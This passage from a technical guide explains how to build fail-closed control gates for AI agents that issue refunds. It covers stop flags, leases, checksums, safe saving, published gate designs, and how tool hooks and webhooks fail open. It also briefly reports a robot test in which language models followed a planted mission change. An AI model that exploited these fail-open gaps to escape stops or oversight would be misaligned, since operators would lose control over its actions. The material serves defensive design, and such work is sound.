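Unlike a change of order, a cascade can change the verdict. Most refunds would pass the screen and never reach the judge, so any bad refund the screen missed would be paid. If it missed a tenth of the refunds that the judge would have refused, the shop would pay about eight more bad refunds a day out of 2,000. Anthropic's figures come from conversations about weapons and don't show how well a screen for refunds would work.

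The shop also can't build a probe, because another company hosts its model and the shop has no access to the numbers inside it. It could instead screen refunds using its own records, and send a refund to the judge if the amount is over $50, the account is new or the customer has had another refund that month. It could also send the judge a random 1% of the refunds the screen clears, to find out what the screen misses.

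## Refusing actions when control state cannot be trusted

A stop flag can read as "run", "stop" or "unknown". The reading is unknown when the record is missing, damaged, out of date or unreachable. Code that stores the flag as true or false has no value for "unknown", so it silently treats such a reading as "run" or "stop", and too often as "run".

### The missing stop file

A simple emergency stop is a file. Staff create one called STOP, and the gate looks for it before each action:

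```
if not file_exists("/shared/STOP"):
    send(refund)
```

This passes any ordinary test, because refunds stop when the file appears. But suppose the file is on a shared disk, and the disk disconnects an hour after a staff member creates it. The gate no longer finds the file, so refunds start again. Renaming the folder has the same effect. A change in permissions can also restart refunds, because Python's usual function for checking whether a file exists may return false when the program lacks permission to look.

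A settings file with an entry such as `stopped: true` has a similar weakness. A program that crashes while saving the file may leave it empty. If the gate treats a missing entry as false, it reads the empty file as "not stopped".

The `is_killed` function in Cohorte AI's monitoring tool also returns only true or false. The tool can save its list of stopped agents to a file, but a restarted program must call a separate `load()` function to restore it. If the developer forgets that call, the list is empty after a restart and every stopped agent counts as running.

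### Requiring a valid "run"

The remedy is to look for permission to run instead of an order to stop. The gate allows an action only if it finds a record that says "run", and only if that record is valid and recent. In the shop, each record could have these fields:

- **State:** "run" or "stop".
- **Scope:** the tool, agent or fleet that the record covers.
- **Version:** the format of the record.
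- **Generation:** a number that goes up by one whenever someone changes the state.
- **Refreshed:** the last time a small helper program confirmed the record, which it does every three seconds.
- **Checksum:** a short number computed from the other fields, which almost always changes if any of them does.

```
read_state(scope):
    try: text = store.get(scope, time_limit = 200 ms)
    on any error or timeout:             return UNKNOWN "no answer"
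    if text is missing or empty:         return UNKNOWN "missing"
    rec = strict_parse(text)
    if rec is INVALID:                   return UNKNOWN "unreadable"
    if rec.version is not 2:             return UNKNOWN "version"
    if checksum(rec) != rec.checksum:    return UNKNOWN "checksum"
    if rec.scope != scope:               return UNKNOWN "wrong scope"
    if rec.generation < highest[scope]:  return UNKNOWN "went backwards"
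    highest[scope] = rec.generation
    if rec.state == "stop":              return STOP
    if rec.state != "run":               return UNKNOWN "impossible value"
    age = now - rec.refreshed
    if age > 10 s or age < -1 s:         return UNKNOWN "old"
    return RUN

stop_is_on(action):
    scopes = scopes_of(action)     # tool, agent, parent agents, fleet
    if scopes is empty:            return TRUE
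    for scope in scopes:
        if read_state(scope) is not RUN: return TRUE
    return FALSE
```

Only the last line of `read_state` returns RUN, so a fault the programmer overlooked is more likely to block a refund than to release one. The test for an empty list matters for the same reason. Without it, an action with no labels would have no records to check, and the loop would end without finding a reason to refuse.

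The gate checks a record's age only when the state is "run", because a "stop" applies however old it is. Age is measured from the last refresh, not from the last change. If staff set the refund tool to "run" in March, that setting is still valid in October as long as the record keeps being refreshed.

A new agent can't do anything until someone creates its record. This adds some work, but it follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

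### Faults and responses

The gate refuses the current action in every row below. In some rows it also latches, so nothing in the record's scope can run until a person has looked at the fault.

| Fault | How the gate detects it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Missing key | The store answers but has no record | Latches if the gate has seen the record before |
| Unreachable store | The connection fails | Tries again for the next action |
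| Timeout | No answer arrives within 200 ms | Tries again for the next action |
| Parse error | The strict parser rejects the text | Reads once more, then latches |
| Failed checksum | The computed number differs from the stored one | Reads once more, then latches |
| Impossible value | The state is neither "run" nor "stop", or a count is negative | Latches |
| Unknown version | The gate doesn't know the format number | Refuses until someone updates the gate or the record |
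| Old timestamp | The last refresh was more than 10 seconds ago | Refuses until a fresh record arrives |
| Lower generation number | The gate has already seen a higher one | Latches |
| Disagreeing replicas | Two copies have the same generation number but different states | Latches |

Replicas (copies of a record) can also differ harmlessly. If one replica contains "stop" at generation 11 and another contains "run" at generation 12, someone has reset the stop and the first replica hasn't been updated yet. The gate can use the replica with the higher generation number. But if only the outdated replica responds, the gate can't detect the newer one and may use the wrong state. The refresh time limits this error, because a replica that is more than ten seconds behind also has an old refresh time.

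A generation number can show that an intact record is out of date, which a checksum can't do. The broker in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) uses such a number to cancel permissions in bulk. It controls the changes agents make to cloud systems, and only it holds the credentials. Each approved action has a signed certificate that includes the number in force when it was signed, and the broker refuses any certificate whose number differs from the current one. Raising the number from 7 to 8 therefore cancels every certificate with a 7.

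If an operator then restores the service from an old backup and the number goes back to 7, any cancelled certificate that is still unused and unexpired becomes valid again. The design by He and Yu doesn't address this case because they assume that the service holding the number is trustworthy. A gate that had recorded the 8 would refuse every action until someone resolved the mismatch.

### When to refuse once and when to latch

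A brief failure to read the store usually ends by itself. Suppose one read in 1,000 fails, and each of the shop's 2,000 daily refunds reads the stop twice. The gate would refuse about four refunds a day. If every failure latched the stop, a manager would have to reset it about four times a day and would soon do so without checking the cause.

The gate can also retry before it refuses. If failures were independent, one retry would reduce refusals to about one every eight months. Real failures come in clusters, so a retry would help less. An outage longer than a minute should alert staff.

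Corruption needs a latch because the gate may not have detected all the damage. A faulty disk or badly written script that made one record unparseable may also have altered another that still parses. Getting an acceptable value on a second read doesn't explain what went wrong with the first. The table includes a single retry only because the gate may have read the file while another program was writing it.

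The latch can't depend on the store that has just failed, so the gate must record the latch locally. It is safer to keep a file that means "clear" than one that means "latched", because losing a "latched" file would release the latch. The gate deletes the "clear" file when it finds corruption, and only a manager's reset creates it again. If the gate restarts and finds no file, it stays stopped.

### Damage that still parses

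Some damaged records still parse without errors. Suppose a worker edits a settings file and writes `"refunds_enabled": "false"`. The quotation marks around `false` make it text instead of a true-or-false value. Python and JavaScript treat any non-empty text as true, so `if refunds_enabled` lets the refunds through. The gate should compare the value with the exact expected value and treat anything else as unknown.

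Numbers can cause the same trouble. Programs use the special value NaN, "not a number", for the result of an impossible calculation, and Python's standard JSON reader accepts it from a file. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. If the amount spent becomes NaN, these two tests give opposite results:

```
if spent + amount > cap: refuse          # never refuses
if not (spent + amount <= cap): refuse   # always refuses
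```

The token bucket and the circuit breaker from the earlier sections have similar weak points. The bucket adds tokens according to the time since its last update. If the stored time of that update becomes zero, which many computers interpret as the start of 1970, the gate adds more than half a century's worth of tokens, filling the bucket. The breaker's code checks only whether its state is CLOSED. If the state is any other text, even a misspelling, and the timer is zero, the code treats the wait as over and allows a trial refund.

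Range checks catch most of these errors. The amount spent has to be a real number between zero and the cap, the time of the last update can't be in the future or earlier than the gate's installation, and the breaker's state has to be one of three words.

A checksum detects accidental changes but not tampering, since anyone who can change the record can also compute a new checksum. A digital signature detects both if the agent can't get the signing key. Verifying a signature is also fast, taking a median of 0.08 milliseconds in He and Yu's broker.

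### What "closed" means for each control

To fail closed, each control has to assume the state in which it would refuse. For a circuit breaker, confusingly, that state is open.

| Control state | Treat unknown as | What a careless restart assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Engaged | Not engaged |
| Circuit breaker | Open, with no automatic trial | Closed, with an empty window |
| Rate cap or budget | Fully spent | Nothing spent |
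| Reservation for an action in progress | Still held | Free |
| List of actions already released | Already released | Never released |
| Human approval | Not given | Not given |

The fifth row covers duplicate refunds. If the gate has lost its record of released refunds, it can't distinguish a first attempt from a repeat, so it should hold a refund until a person or a program has checked the order with the payment service.

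Approval already fails closed in most systems, because the gate requires evidence that someone said yes. Whether a policy rule fails closed can also depend on its wording. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that assess an action based on what the agent has done before. One rule blocks a high-risk agent from acting outside the company unless the agent's history includes a human approval, so it also blocks the action if the history is lost.

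Another of their rules stops confidential information from passing between two sides of a company, such as its advisers and its traders. It blocks an action if the shared record shows that the agent has already seen the other side's data. If that record is lost, the rule allows the action because nothing shows that the agent has seen the data. A third rule limits the number of steps in a task, but losing the history resets the count to zero.

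The shop could have the same problem with a rule against refunding an order twice. "Refuse if the record shows an earlier refund" fails open when the record is missing. "Refuse unless the record shows that no refund has gone out" fails closed, but it requires the order record to include a refund total even when that total is zero.

### Permissions that expire

If the gate keeps a copy of the last state it read, and the network fails just before a staff member presses the stop, the gate may go on releasing refunds until the network recovers. If the gate instead holds a lease, which is permission to act that expires unless renewed, losing contact has the same effect as a stop because the gate can't renew the lease.

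| | Stop flag with a saved copy | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| What stops the agent | A message that arrives | A renewal that doesn't arrive |
| If contact is lost | The agent carries on with the old value | The agent stops when the lease runs out |
| What it needs in normal work | Nothing until someone presses the stop | A renewal every few seconds |
| Typical error | Runs when it should have stopped | Stops when it could have run |

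Suppose the shop uses a 10-second lease and the gate asks for a renewal every three seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The gate asks for a renewal and starts counting 10 seconds |
| 0.1 s | The answer arrives: "run" |
| 0.2 s | The network fails |
| 1 s | A staff member presses the stop, but the message can't reach the gate |
| 3, 6 and 9 s | The gate asks again and gets no answer |
| 10 s | The lease runs out and the gate refuses every refund |

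The gate can therefore release refunds for almost ten seconds after it loses contact, but no longer. In the runaway loop, which issues a $40 refund every five seconds, that allows at most two more refunds. With 100 agents in the same loop, it allows up to 200, or $8,000. Refunds that the gate has already released can still finish after that.

With this timing, a network failure of less than six seconds has no effect, because at least one renewal gets through before the lease ends.

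He and Yu's broker works much like a lease. Each copy of the broker fetches the current generation number from a central service every five seconds and discards it five seconds later. If it can't reach the service, it treats the certificate as cancelled. With the network working, the brokers started refusing requests 2.6 seconds after the number changed on average, and 5.2 seconds at most. In a test with 1,000 requests during a simulated network failure, the broker refused every request made after its saved number had expired.

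Checking the saved number took 0.03 milliseconds and asking the service took 2.4 milliseconds, a difference that hardly matters at the shop's volume. A gate that reads the record before every action, and refuses the action if it can't read the record, behaves like a gate with a zero-length lease.

Some permissions also outlast the lease. For each approved action, the broker obtains a temporary credential, which lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes but 15 minutes on Amazon's cloud, the shortest period Amazon allows there. Changing the generation number doesn't cancel existing credentials, so the agent may take 15 minutes to stop instead of five seconds. Each credential works only for a limited operation and resource, which reduces the damage a stolen one could do.

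### Clocks

If the service sends a lease's expiry time, such as 14:05:10, the gate's clock has to match the service's. A gate whose clock is 30 seconds slow would treat a 10-second lease as a 40-second one. It is safer for the service to send the lease's length and for the gate to time it.

The gate should start counting the lease when it sends its request, as in the example, not when the answer arrives, because the service may read the state at any moment in between. If the answer takes two seconds and the gate starts counting on arrival, the lease can last until 12 seconds after the service read the state as "run".

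The gate also needs a reliable clock for timing leases. An ordinary clock can jump backwards when the computer corrects its time, which lengthens any lease in progress. A monotonic clock only counts forward, but the standard one on Linux pauses while the machine is suspended, so a gate could resume an hour later and accept an expired lease as valid. Another Linux clock, CLOCK_BOOTTIME, keeps counting during suspension.

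Whatever clock it uses, the gate can still act on an expired lease if it freezes between checking the lease and sending the refund. The lease might have two seconds left when the gate checks it, and the gate might then freeze for a minute before sending the refund. The shop can shorten this gap by having the gate check the lease last, but it can close the gap only if the program that pays also rejects old permissions. A payment queue that the shop runs itself could do that by comparing generation numbers, but an outside payment service usually can't.

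### Saving state safely

The obvious way to save a record is to open the file and write over it. That empties the file first, so a crash at the wrong moment leaves nothing, and a program that reads the file at that moment finds it empty. A safer procedure replaces the whole file in one step:

1. Write the complete new record, with its checksum, to a temporary file in the same folder.
2. Flush the file, which makes the operating system put the data on the disk instead of keeping it in memory.
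3. Rename the temporary file to the name of the real one. On Linux and similar systems this step is atomic, so a reader finds either the whole old record or the whole new one.
4. Flush the folder too, so that the new name survives a power cut.
5. Read the record back, and only then tell the staff member that the stop is on.

Skipping the second step can leave a file with the right name and no contents after a power cut. The temporary file has to be in the same folder because a rename between two disks is a copy, which can fail halfway. If two programs may write at once, each should also check that the generation number hasn't changed since it read the record. Otherwise, one program's reset could overwrite another's stop.

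The gate should save changes in an order that leaves it too strict, rather than too permissive, if it crashes partway through. When someone presses the stop, the gate refuses actions immediately and then saves the record. When someone resets the stop, it saves the record before allowing actions. It also saves the reservation for a refund before sending the refund. If it crashes between those two steps, the budget counts a $40 refund that the shop never paid, which is easier to correct than one it paid but didn't record.

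Most databases already do this, so the shop can keep its control state in one. The shop still needs to check the state's age, range and generation number, because a database will store a wrong value if it is given one.

### Restarting without a fresh allowance

A program that keeps its counters in memory loses them when it restarts. If it then starts with a full token bucket, each restart gives the agent a new allowance. The bucket in the refund example holds five refunds and refills at 20 an hour. If the runaway loop also crashes the gate, and the hosting system restarts the gate every 30 seconds, the agent can issue five refunds after each restart. That comes to $400 a minute, compared with $480 with no cap.

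The shop could start the bucket empty instead. Honest customers would wait three minutes for the first refund, and the bucket would take 15 minutes to fill. A daily budget is harder to restart this way, since an empty one would block refunds until the next day. The gate can rebuild it by adding up the day's refunds in the payment service's log, which also includes any refund in progress during the crash.

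A toolkit can lose a counter without restarting. Microsoft's *Tutorial 14 — Kill Switch & Rate Limiting* explains that its limiter for requests between services stores at most 100,000 agents' buckets by default and deletes the oldest bucket to save memory when another agent arrives. New buckets start full, so an agent that returns after losing its bucket should get a full allowance. The tutorial doesn't state this consequence, but a developer can test it by setting the limit to 10 and sending requests from 11 agents.

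Whether forgetting a bucket does any harm depends on how quickly it would have refilled anyway. A bucket that holds *b* tokens and refills at rate *r* is always full after going unused for *b*/*r*, so the limiter can safely forget it after that time.

| Bucket | Safe to forget after |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's default: 20 requests, refilling at 10 a second | 2 seconds |
| The shop's refund bucket: 5 refunds, refilling at 20 an hour | 15 minutes |
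| The shop's night budget: $300, refilling at $125 an hour | 2.4 hours |
| A lifetime budget for one conversation | Never, while the conversation can continue |

The deletion therefore hardly matters with Microsoft's settings, but with the shop's settings an agent could regain up to $300. A shop with one agent won't reach 100,000 buckets, but a company that gives every conversation its own identity might.

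After a restart, a circuit breaker's window of recent results is empty, so a breaker that needs 20 results can't trip until the agent has attempted 20 more refunds. The breaker should save its window, or stay open until someone has checked the payment service.

Actions in progress during a crash are the hardest to handle. The broker described by He and Yu records each certificate as used before it acts, and never reuses a certificate unless it can prove that the action didn't happen. It also sends the cloud service an idempotency token, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request. After a restart, the broker looks up that token to find out what happened.

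He and Yu simulated 50 crashes. In the 25 that came before the broker contacted the cloud service, nothing changed. In the other 25, the broker used a lookup on the service to work out the correct result each time, and it made no change twice. If a service doesn't offer such a lookup, the broker treats the certificate as used, and the agent has to apply for a new one. A builder should make someone check what happened before that second application goes through, because a new certificate would also permit a second payment.

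### Three published designs

Several designs for agent gates are described as failing closed. They differ in which component refuses actions when the decision-making component is down, and in how much evidence there is that the refusal works.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate that returns "permit", "defer" or "deny". The program that carries out an action runs it only with a signed permit, so no action can get through a crashed gate. If the gate crashes or times out, the result is "deny". If the network fails, the result is "deny" or "defer", depending on how the operator has configured it.

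Deferring suits work that can wait, but a long outage could leave the shop with hundreds of deferred refunds. Faramesh makes a new decision on each deferred action when conditions change, so an old approval wouldn't be enough to release those refunds. But they would all come up for decision at once, and the rate cap would have to hold most of them back.

In Fatmi's tests on a single computer, the gate denied or deferred all 200 actions during timeouts or with its kill switch on. With 200 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. By the paper's definition, though, about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit even when nobody was trying to get around the gate. Fatmi attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced on purpose, but the gate should have refused under those conditions. At that rate, a system handling 2,000 refunds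 a day would issue one or two of them without a valid permit.

Kaptein and colleagues recommend failing closed wherever a regulation requires the controls, so that a timeout blocks the action. In the product they describe, from the company Kyvvu, the agent's program calls a separate policy engine before each step. When the engine is down, the program has to block the action itself. If a developer forgets to handle the timeout, the design fails open despite the recommendation in its documentation.

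Kyvvu's shared record of agents' actions can also lag when many agents work at once. According to the paper, the engine may then miss a violation. This lag is a milder form of the unknown reading, and the engine can't detect it unless the record shows how old it is.

| Design | If the gate can't decide | How old its information may be | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faramesh | Denies or defers | A permit can carry an expiry time | 200 refusals out of 200, on one computer |
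| Sovereign Execution Broker | Treats the permission as cancelled | About 5 seconds | 1,000 refusals out of 1,000, in a simulated network failure |
| Runtime Governance for AI Agents | Blocks, as a recommendation | No limit given | None |

He and Yu's design has the clearest rule and the best evidence, though its designers ran the tests and nobody else has repeated them. In all three designs, the agent stops working when the gate is down, a drawback weighed in the next section.

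### Defaults in common tools

A developer who adds a check to existing software also inherits how that software handles failures. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, can run a hook before each tool call. The hook reports its decision partly through its exit code, a number every program returns when it ends.

| Result of the hook | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Code 2 | Blocks the tool call |
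| Code 0 and no output | Continues to the usual permission step |
| Any other code | Reports an error and, for most kinds of hook, lets the call proceed |

The Prompt Shelf quotes a warning in the official documentation that the last row includes code 1, which most programs return when they fail. A Python hook that crashes returns 1, so the crash doesn't block the tool call. Hooks that contact a web service also let the call proceed by default after a failed connection, an error or a timeout, according to Armadillo's *claude code hooks*. The time limit is ten minutes unless the developer changes it.

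A sample script in Anthropic's documentation has only two outcomes, block and allow, so it allows commands it cannot check. It is meant to block commands that include `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The script extracts the command with a program called jq, then searches the result for `rm -rf`. If jq is missing or fails, the result is empty, so the search finds nothing and the script returns 0, as it would for a harmless command. The usual permission step may still stop the deletion, but an agent working unattended may already have permission.

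A developer could replace the line that extracts the command with this:

```
COMMAND=$(jq -er '.tool_input.command') || {
    echo "Could not read the command, so the hook blocked it" >&2
    exit 2
}
```

This covers a missing jq, damaged input and an absent command. It doesn't help if the script itself is missing, because a script that never starts can't return 2. According to the independent guide claude.nagdy.me, from version 2.1.295 a developer can set `onFailure` to "block" so that Claude Code refuses the call when the hook fails.

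Kubernetes is a system for running software across many machines. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* explains that it can send each proposed change to an admission webhook, an outside program that may reject the change. The `failurePolicy` setting determines what happens if that program doesn't answer properly. "Fail" rejects the change, and "Ignore" lets it through.

Add-ons often come with this setting already chosen. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* states that version 2.13 of KEDA, which adjusts how many copies of a program are running, sets its webhooks to "Ignore". Users who want the check to be compulsory have to change this to "Fail". The example settings for a different add-on, in caas-team's *webhookController.mutatingWebhookConfiguration*, combine "Ignore" with a ten-second time limit. With these settings, a webhook that hangs delays each change by ten seconds, after which the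 change goes through unchecked.

Libraries for services that store program settings commonly take a default value from the programmer, to return when the service can't be reached. The safe default is the value that blocks refunds, which is true for a flag named `stop_refunds` and false for one named `refunds_enabled`. The gate receives only true or false, which doesn't show whether someone stopped refunds or the service was unreachable. If the library can also return the reason for the value, the gate should log it so that staff who find refunds blocked know the cause.

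## Deciding when refusing everything would do more harm

Refusing every action that a gate can't check is safe only if waiting does no harm. Delaying a $40 refund does almost none, but delaying a warning that a customer's heater may catch fire could injure someone, and so could leaving a robot arm holding a heavy load above someone's hands. Even in the shop, the rule makes the agent halt more often, because it stops whenever any data store that the gate must read fails.

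### The price of each required store

Google Cloud's *Architecting disaster recovery for cloud infrastructure outages* warns that an application without backup arrangements can't be more available than the products it uses. An agent behind a fail-closed gate likewise can't be more available than the stores it depends on.

A store that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Suppose the gate needs three such stores, for the stop record, the refund budget and the order records. If they fail independently, all three work about 99.7% of the time (0.999³), and the agent halts for about 130 minutes in 30 days.

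| What the gate needs | Time halted in 30 days |
|---|---|
| One store at 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| Three different stores, all of them | 130 minutes |
| The same three, and a hosted model judge at 99.5% | 345 minutes |
| Any two of three copies of one store | 8 seconds |
| Any one of three copies | 0.003 seconds |

At 2,000 refunds a day, the first row delays about 60 refunds a month and the third about 480.

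If the three required stores ran on one machine, they would fail together, and the second row would fall to 43 minutes. But failing together defeats the purpose of backup copies, and the last two rows assume that it almost never happens. Google Cloud (2026) describes such a failure in its London region on October 20, 2026. One of a data center's two power lines was disconnected for repairs when the other failed. Two controllers, one active and one on standby, should have started the generators. But both ran the same program and read the same sensors, which still showed live voltage on the disconnected line, so neither started the generators, and the batteries ran out.

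That disruption lasted just over six hours, as much downtime as a store with 99.9% availability would have in eight months. Downtime that averages 43 minutes a month can come as one outage a year that lasts a whole working day, so the shop should plan for refunds that wait until evening.

### Comparing the two losses

Suppose an outage lasts *d* minutes, and halting the agent costs *h* a minute. If the agent runs unchecked instead, it loses *L* a minute whenever it is faulty, which it is with probability *p*. Halting then costs *hd*, and running unchecked costs *pLd* on average. Halting is cheaper when

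*p* > *h*/*L*

Say each delayed refund costs the shop $0.50 in staff time and goodwill. The 60 refunds delayed in 43 minutes cost $30, so *h* is about $0.69. In the runaway loop, *L* is $480. The shop should therefore halt if the chance of a fault during an outage exceeds about one in 690.

If such a fault is active for ten minutes in an average month, the chance that it is active at any random moment is one in 4,320. Running unchecked would then cost $4.80 a month, while halting would cost $30. On these invented figures, the shop should let the refunds through.

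That answer holds only if faults are no more common during outages than at other times, which is doubtful. A faulty agent can cause the outage, for example by sending the order database a thousand retries a second. The documentation of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to AI models, describes how one slow data store can bring down the database and then the whole gateway. An attacker who knows that the gate fails open can disable the gate's data store first. And staff make hurried changes in an emergency, any of which may break the gate.

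| Share of outage time with a faulty agent | Halting, per month | Running unchecked, per month |
|---|---|---|
| One minute in 4,320 | $30 | $4.80 |
| One minute in 690 | $30 | $30 |
| One minute in ten | $30 | $2,074 |

The fault would also last longer than usual, because the stop and the breaker may need the store that has failed. In the worst case, one hundred agents in the same loop would lose $48,000 a minute. A small shop might reasonably pay $30 a month to rule that out, even if letting agents run were better on average.

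So the shop should halt refunds. By the same comparison, running can be the better choice for a lookup, where a wrong action does little harm, or for an agent that repairs crashed servers, where each minute it is halted prolongs an outage.

### Google's checking service

Google decided in favor of failing open after an outage on June 12, 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on the outage. Ventrata was a Google customer, and the outage disrupted its online checkout and payments.

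Google's cloud uses a program called Service Control to check whether each request is authorized and within the caller's quota, or usage limit. In May, Google added a new quota check whose code couldn't handle blank fields. The company released it one region at a time, but the fault stayed hidden because no policy used the new code until someone inserted one with blank fields.

| Time since the bad policy | What happened |
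|---|---|
| Seconds | The policy spread worldwide, and Service Control crashed and restarted repeatedly |
| 2 minutes | Engineers began work |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause |
| 25 minutes | A "red button" that switched off the faulty check was ready |
| 40 minutes | The switch had reached every region, and smaller regions were recovering |
| About 1 hour | Google posted its first notice, late because its status page was down too |
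| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The last large region recovered |

Requests failed because Service Control had crashed and couldn't approve them. Google's report doesn't describe a decision to fail closed. Google promised to split Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that one broken check would no longer block requests.

This makes sense for quotas, since a customer who exceeds a limit for an hour only uses some extra capacity. It would be dangerous for authority checks, because strangers could use other people's accounts. Google doesn't say which checks its promise covers. A builder who splits a gate into quota and authority checks has to choose a default for each.

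Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that as well. If their agents had failed open that morning, the agents would have been running without checks or monitoring.

A separate problem made recovery slowest in the largest regions, where the restarting programs all read the same database at once and overloaded it. The shop's gates could overload the stop record in the same way after an outage, so each gate should wait a random time before it retries, and longer after each failure.

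### Cloudflare's killswitch

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites. On December 5, 2025, its staff were rushing to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a tool for building web pages. An internal testing tool didn't support the change they were making, so they turned it off with a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a rule that is causing problems.

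Cloudflare had used the killswitch many times, but never on a rule whose action was "execute", which runs another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but a later line of code tried to read the skipped rule's result, which didn't exist, and crashed. The bug had been there for years. Websites that carried about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes, until staff reversed the change, according to Cloudflare (2025). Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) discusses this part of the incident under the heading "Burned by a system designed to improve reliability".

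The killswitch reached every server within seconds, as an emergency control should, but that speed left no time to notice the bug on a few servers first. An emergency stop for agents has the same problem, but its designers can limit the harm from a bug. If the shop's stop code crashes on an unfamiliar scope, such as a subagent, the gate can refuse that scope's actions and keep serving other scopes.

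Cloudflare decided that its systems should log such errors and either fall back on a known good state or let traffic through without scoring it. The disabled rule only ran tests, so letting traffic through on December 5 would have sacrificed little protection. The choice would have been harder if the live rules had crashed in a similar way, because failing open would have exposed websites just as attackers learned of the React flaw.

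In 2026, Cloudflare reported that its systems now try the last good configuration first. If they have none, they fail open or closed according to a decision made in advance for each case. The test is whether reduced service is better than no service. It usually is for a website, but for a refund tool, reduced service would mean payments that nobody has checked.

### Why web rate limiters fail open

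Engineers who run web services often design rate limiters to fail open. In *Scaling your API with rate limiters*, Tarjan, of the payments company Stripe, advises catching every error in the limiter's code so that neither a bug nor the loss of the store that holds the counters affects requests. LaunchDarkly, whose software switches features on and off, likewise describes its central limiter as designed "to fail dangerously", meaning that it allows all traffic through when the store is down.

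Tarjan also recommends a kill switch for the limiter, in case it blocks good traffic. The name is confusing because Stripe's switch, Google's red button and Cloudflare's killswitch all turn off a check or a rule, whereas the emergency stop for an agent turns off the agent. A builder who copies a "kill switch" from web software may end up with a control that lets everything through.

The advice is sound for Stripe's purpose of keeping its service available. Most of the time the service isn't overloaded, so an hour without the limiter may do no harm. If an overload occurs, engineers can see it, and Stripe has three other limiters for different kinds of strain. The harm mostly ends when the traffic falls.

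| | Limiter that protects a server | Cap on an agent's refunds |
|---|---|---|
| What it guards against | Too many requests at once | Wrong payments, even at a slow pace |
| Harm from one extra action | Almost none | Up to the full refund |
| Natural ceiling without it | The server's capacity | The balance of the account |
| How staff notice | The service slows down | Perhaps only in the accounts |
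| After the limiter returns | The load falls | The money is still gone |

Tarjan's test for using a limiter is whether users can slow down without changing the outcome of their requests. Most refunds pass that test, since $40 paid this evening is worth about as much as $40 paid at noon. This is a reason for the refund cap to fail closed.

The shop's limit on lookups is closer to Stripe's case. It mainly protects the order database, so it can fail open as long as another check still restricts the agent to the current customer's orders.

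### Agents that are dangerous to stop

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, put a gate between a robot's planning software and its motors. If the gate crashes, the robot halts. They concede that this default may cause failures in time-critical tasks, and they list backup gates and watchdogs, which detect a crashed program, as future work.

Their simulations show why halting isn't always safe. When something went wrong, attempts to return the robot to an earlier safe state succeeded only 53% of the time, partly because some tasks have no such state. A failed attempt can leave a real arm unable to get back to a safe position. The simulations covered forbidden requests and faults in the robot's work, such as a failed grasp, but not a crash of the gate, so they don't show how often the fail-closed default would hurt someone.

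Qin and colleagues advise leaving the fastest reflexes, such as collision avoidance, to the motor controller or to hardware instead of sending them through the gate, because a delay of less than a millisecond can matter. A robot whose gate has crashed can then still avoid a person. A builder can apply the same idea to any agent by identifying the actions that keep people safe and letting them run without passing through the gate.

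Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, note that an attacker can use repeated false warnings to stop a robot that halts when in doubt from moving, without breaking any safety rule. Their design gives each robot a signed mission, which lists the places, objects and actions its operator has approved. One gate checks every action against the mission, and a second checks that the action is physically safe. In 240 trials with two language models, the models followed a planted change to the mission 109 times, and the first gate rejected all 109 actions.

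Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a hospital robot that must bring medicine to Nurse Station 101 by 14:30. On the way, its camera reads a notice that the station is closed and that deliveries should go to Station 103. The gate refuses the change, which defeats an attacker who printed the notice, but if the notice is true, the medicine doesn't arrive. They recommend measuring completed missions separately from blocked attacks, because a robot that never moves would otherwise look perfectly secure.

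One remedy is for the operator to approve a small set of emergency actions before the robot sets out. For the hospital robot, these might be slowing down, pulling over to the nearest marked bay and calling a nurse. The robot stores the list so it can use it without a network, and fixed code rather than the language model decides when to do so. Each action should reduce the danger in almost any situation, and no combination of them should let the robot carry on with its mission. Approved actions can still cause problems. A robot parked in a marked bay may block a fire exit, or a false warning may keep it there all day.

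The shop's agent can have such a set too. It might send a fixed message saying that a person will reply, and put the conversation in the staff queue.

### Between open and closed

When a data store is down, the shop can limit what the agent may do instead of refusing everything. It can't do this if the gate has read "stop" or has latched after finding damaged data, because reduced service is only for cases where it is unclear whether the agent should be stopped.

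The simplest alternative to refusing everything is to allow reads and refuse writes. Customers can still ask where a parcel is, and the agent can't pay out money. But a read can do harm, for instance by showing one customer another's address. Some tools that look read-only also change data, such as a lookup that marks a message as answered. The agent may also tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the gate has refused it, so the refusal message should state that no refund was sent.

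The gate can also keep using the last good copy of its data for a while. How long depends on what the data controls.

| Data | How long an old copy is usable | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | A day | A new rule takes effect late |
| Order record | A few minutes, for answering questions only | The agent gives an old delivery status |
| Stop record | Ten seconds, the length of the lease | Someone presses the stop and the gate doesn't know |
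| Amount spent today | Not at all | Every gate spends the same remaining money |

A copy of the policy counts as "last good" if the software could read it, even if it permits refunds of ten times the price. An expiry time limits how long such a mistake lasts, provided that a restart doesn't reset the timer.

For refunds, each gate can hold a small reserve. While everything works, the central ledger sets aside $500 for each gate and subtracts it from the day's budget. If the ledger fails, each gate can spend its own $500 and then has to stop. Because the ledger has already counted this money, the gates together can't overspend the budget.

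If the shop issues 2,000 refunds a day at $40 each, a $500 reserve pays for 12 of them, or about nine minutes of normal business through a single gate. That would cover a brief outage but not one that lasts all morning. A runaway agent would use up the reserve in about a minute. The most the shop can lose is the reserve multiplied by the number of gates, so ten gates would put $5,000 at risk. Like the gate's other counters, the reserve's balance has to survive a restart.

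### Human override

As a last resort, a person can override the controls. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) defines "break glass" procedures as ones that let certain people raise their own access rights to deal with a severe incident. These procedures work only if they don't depend on the system that has failed.

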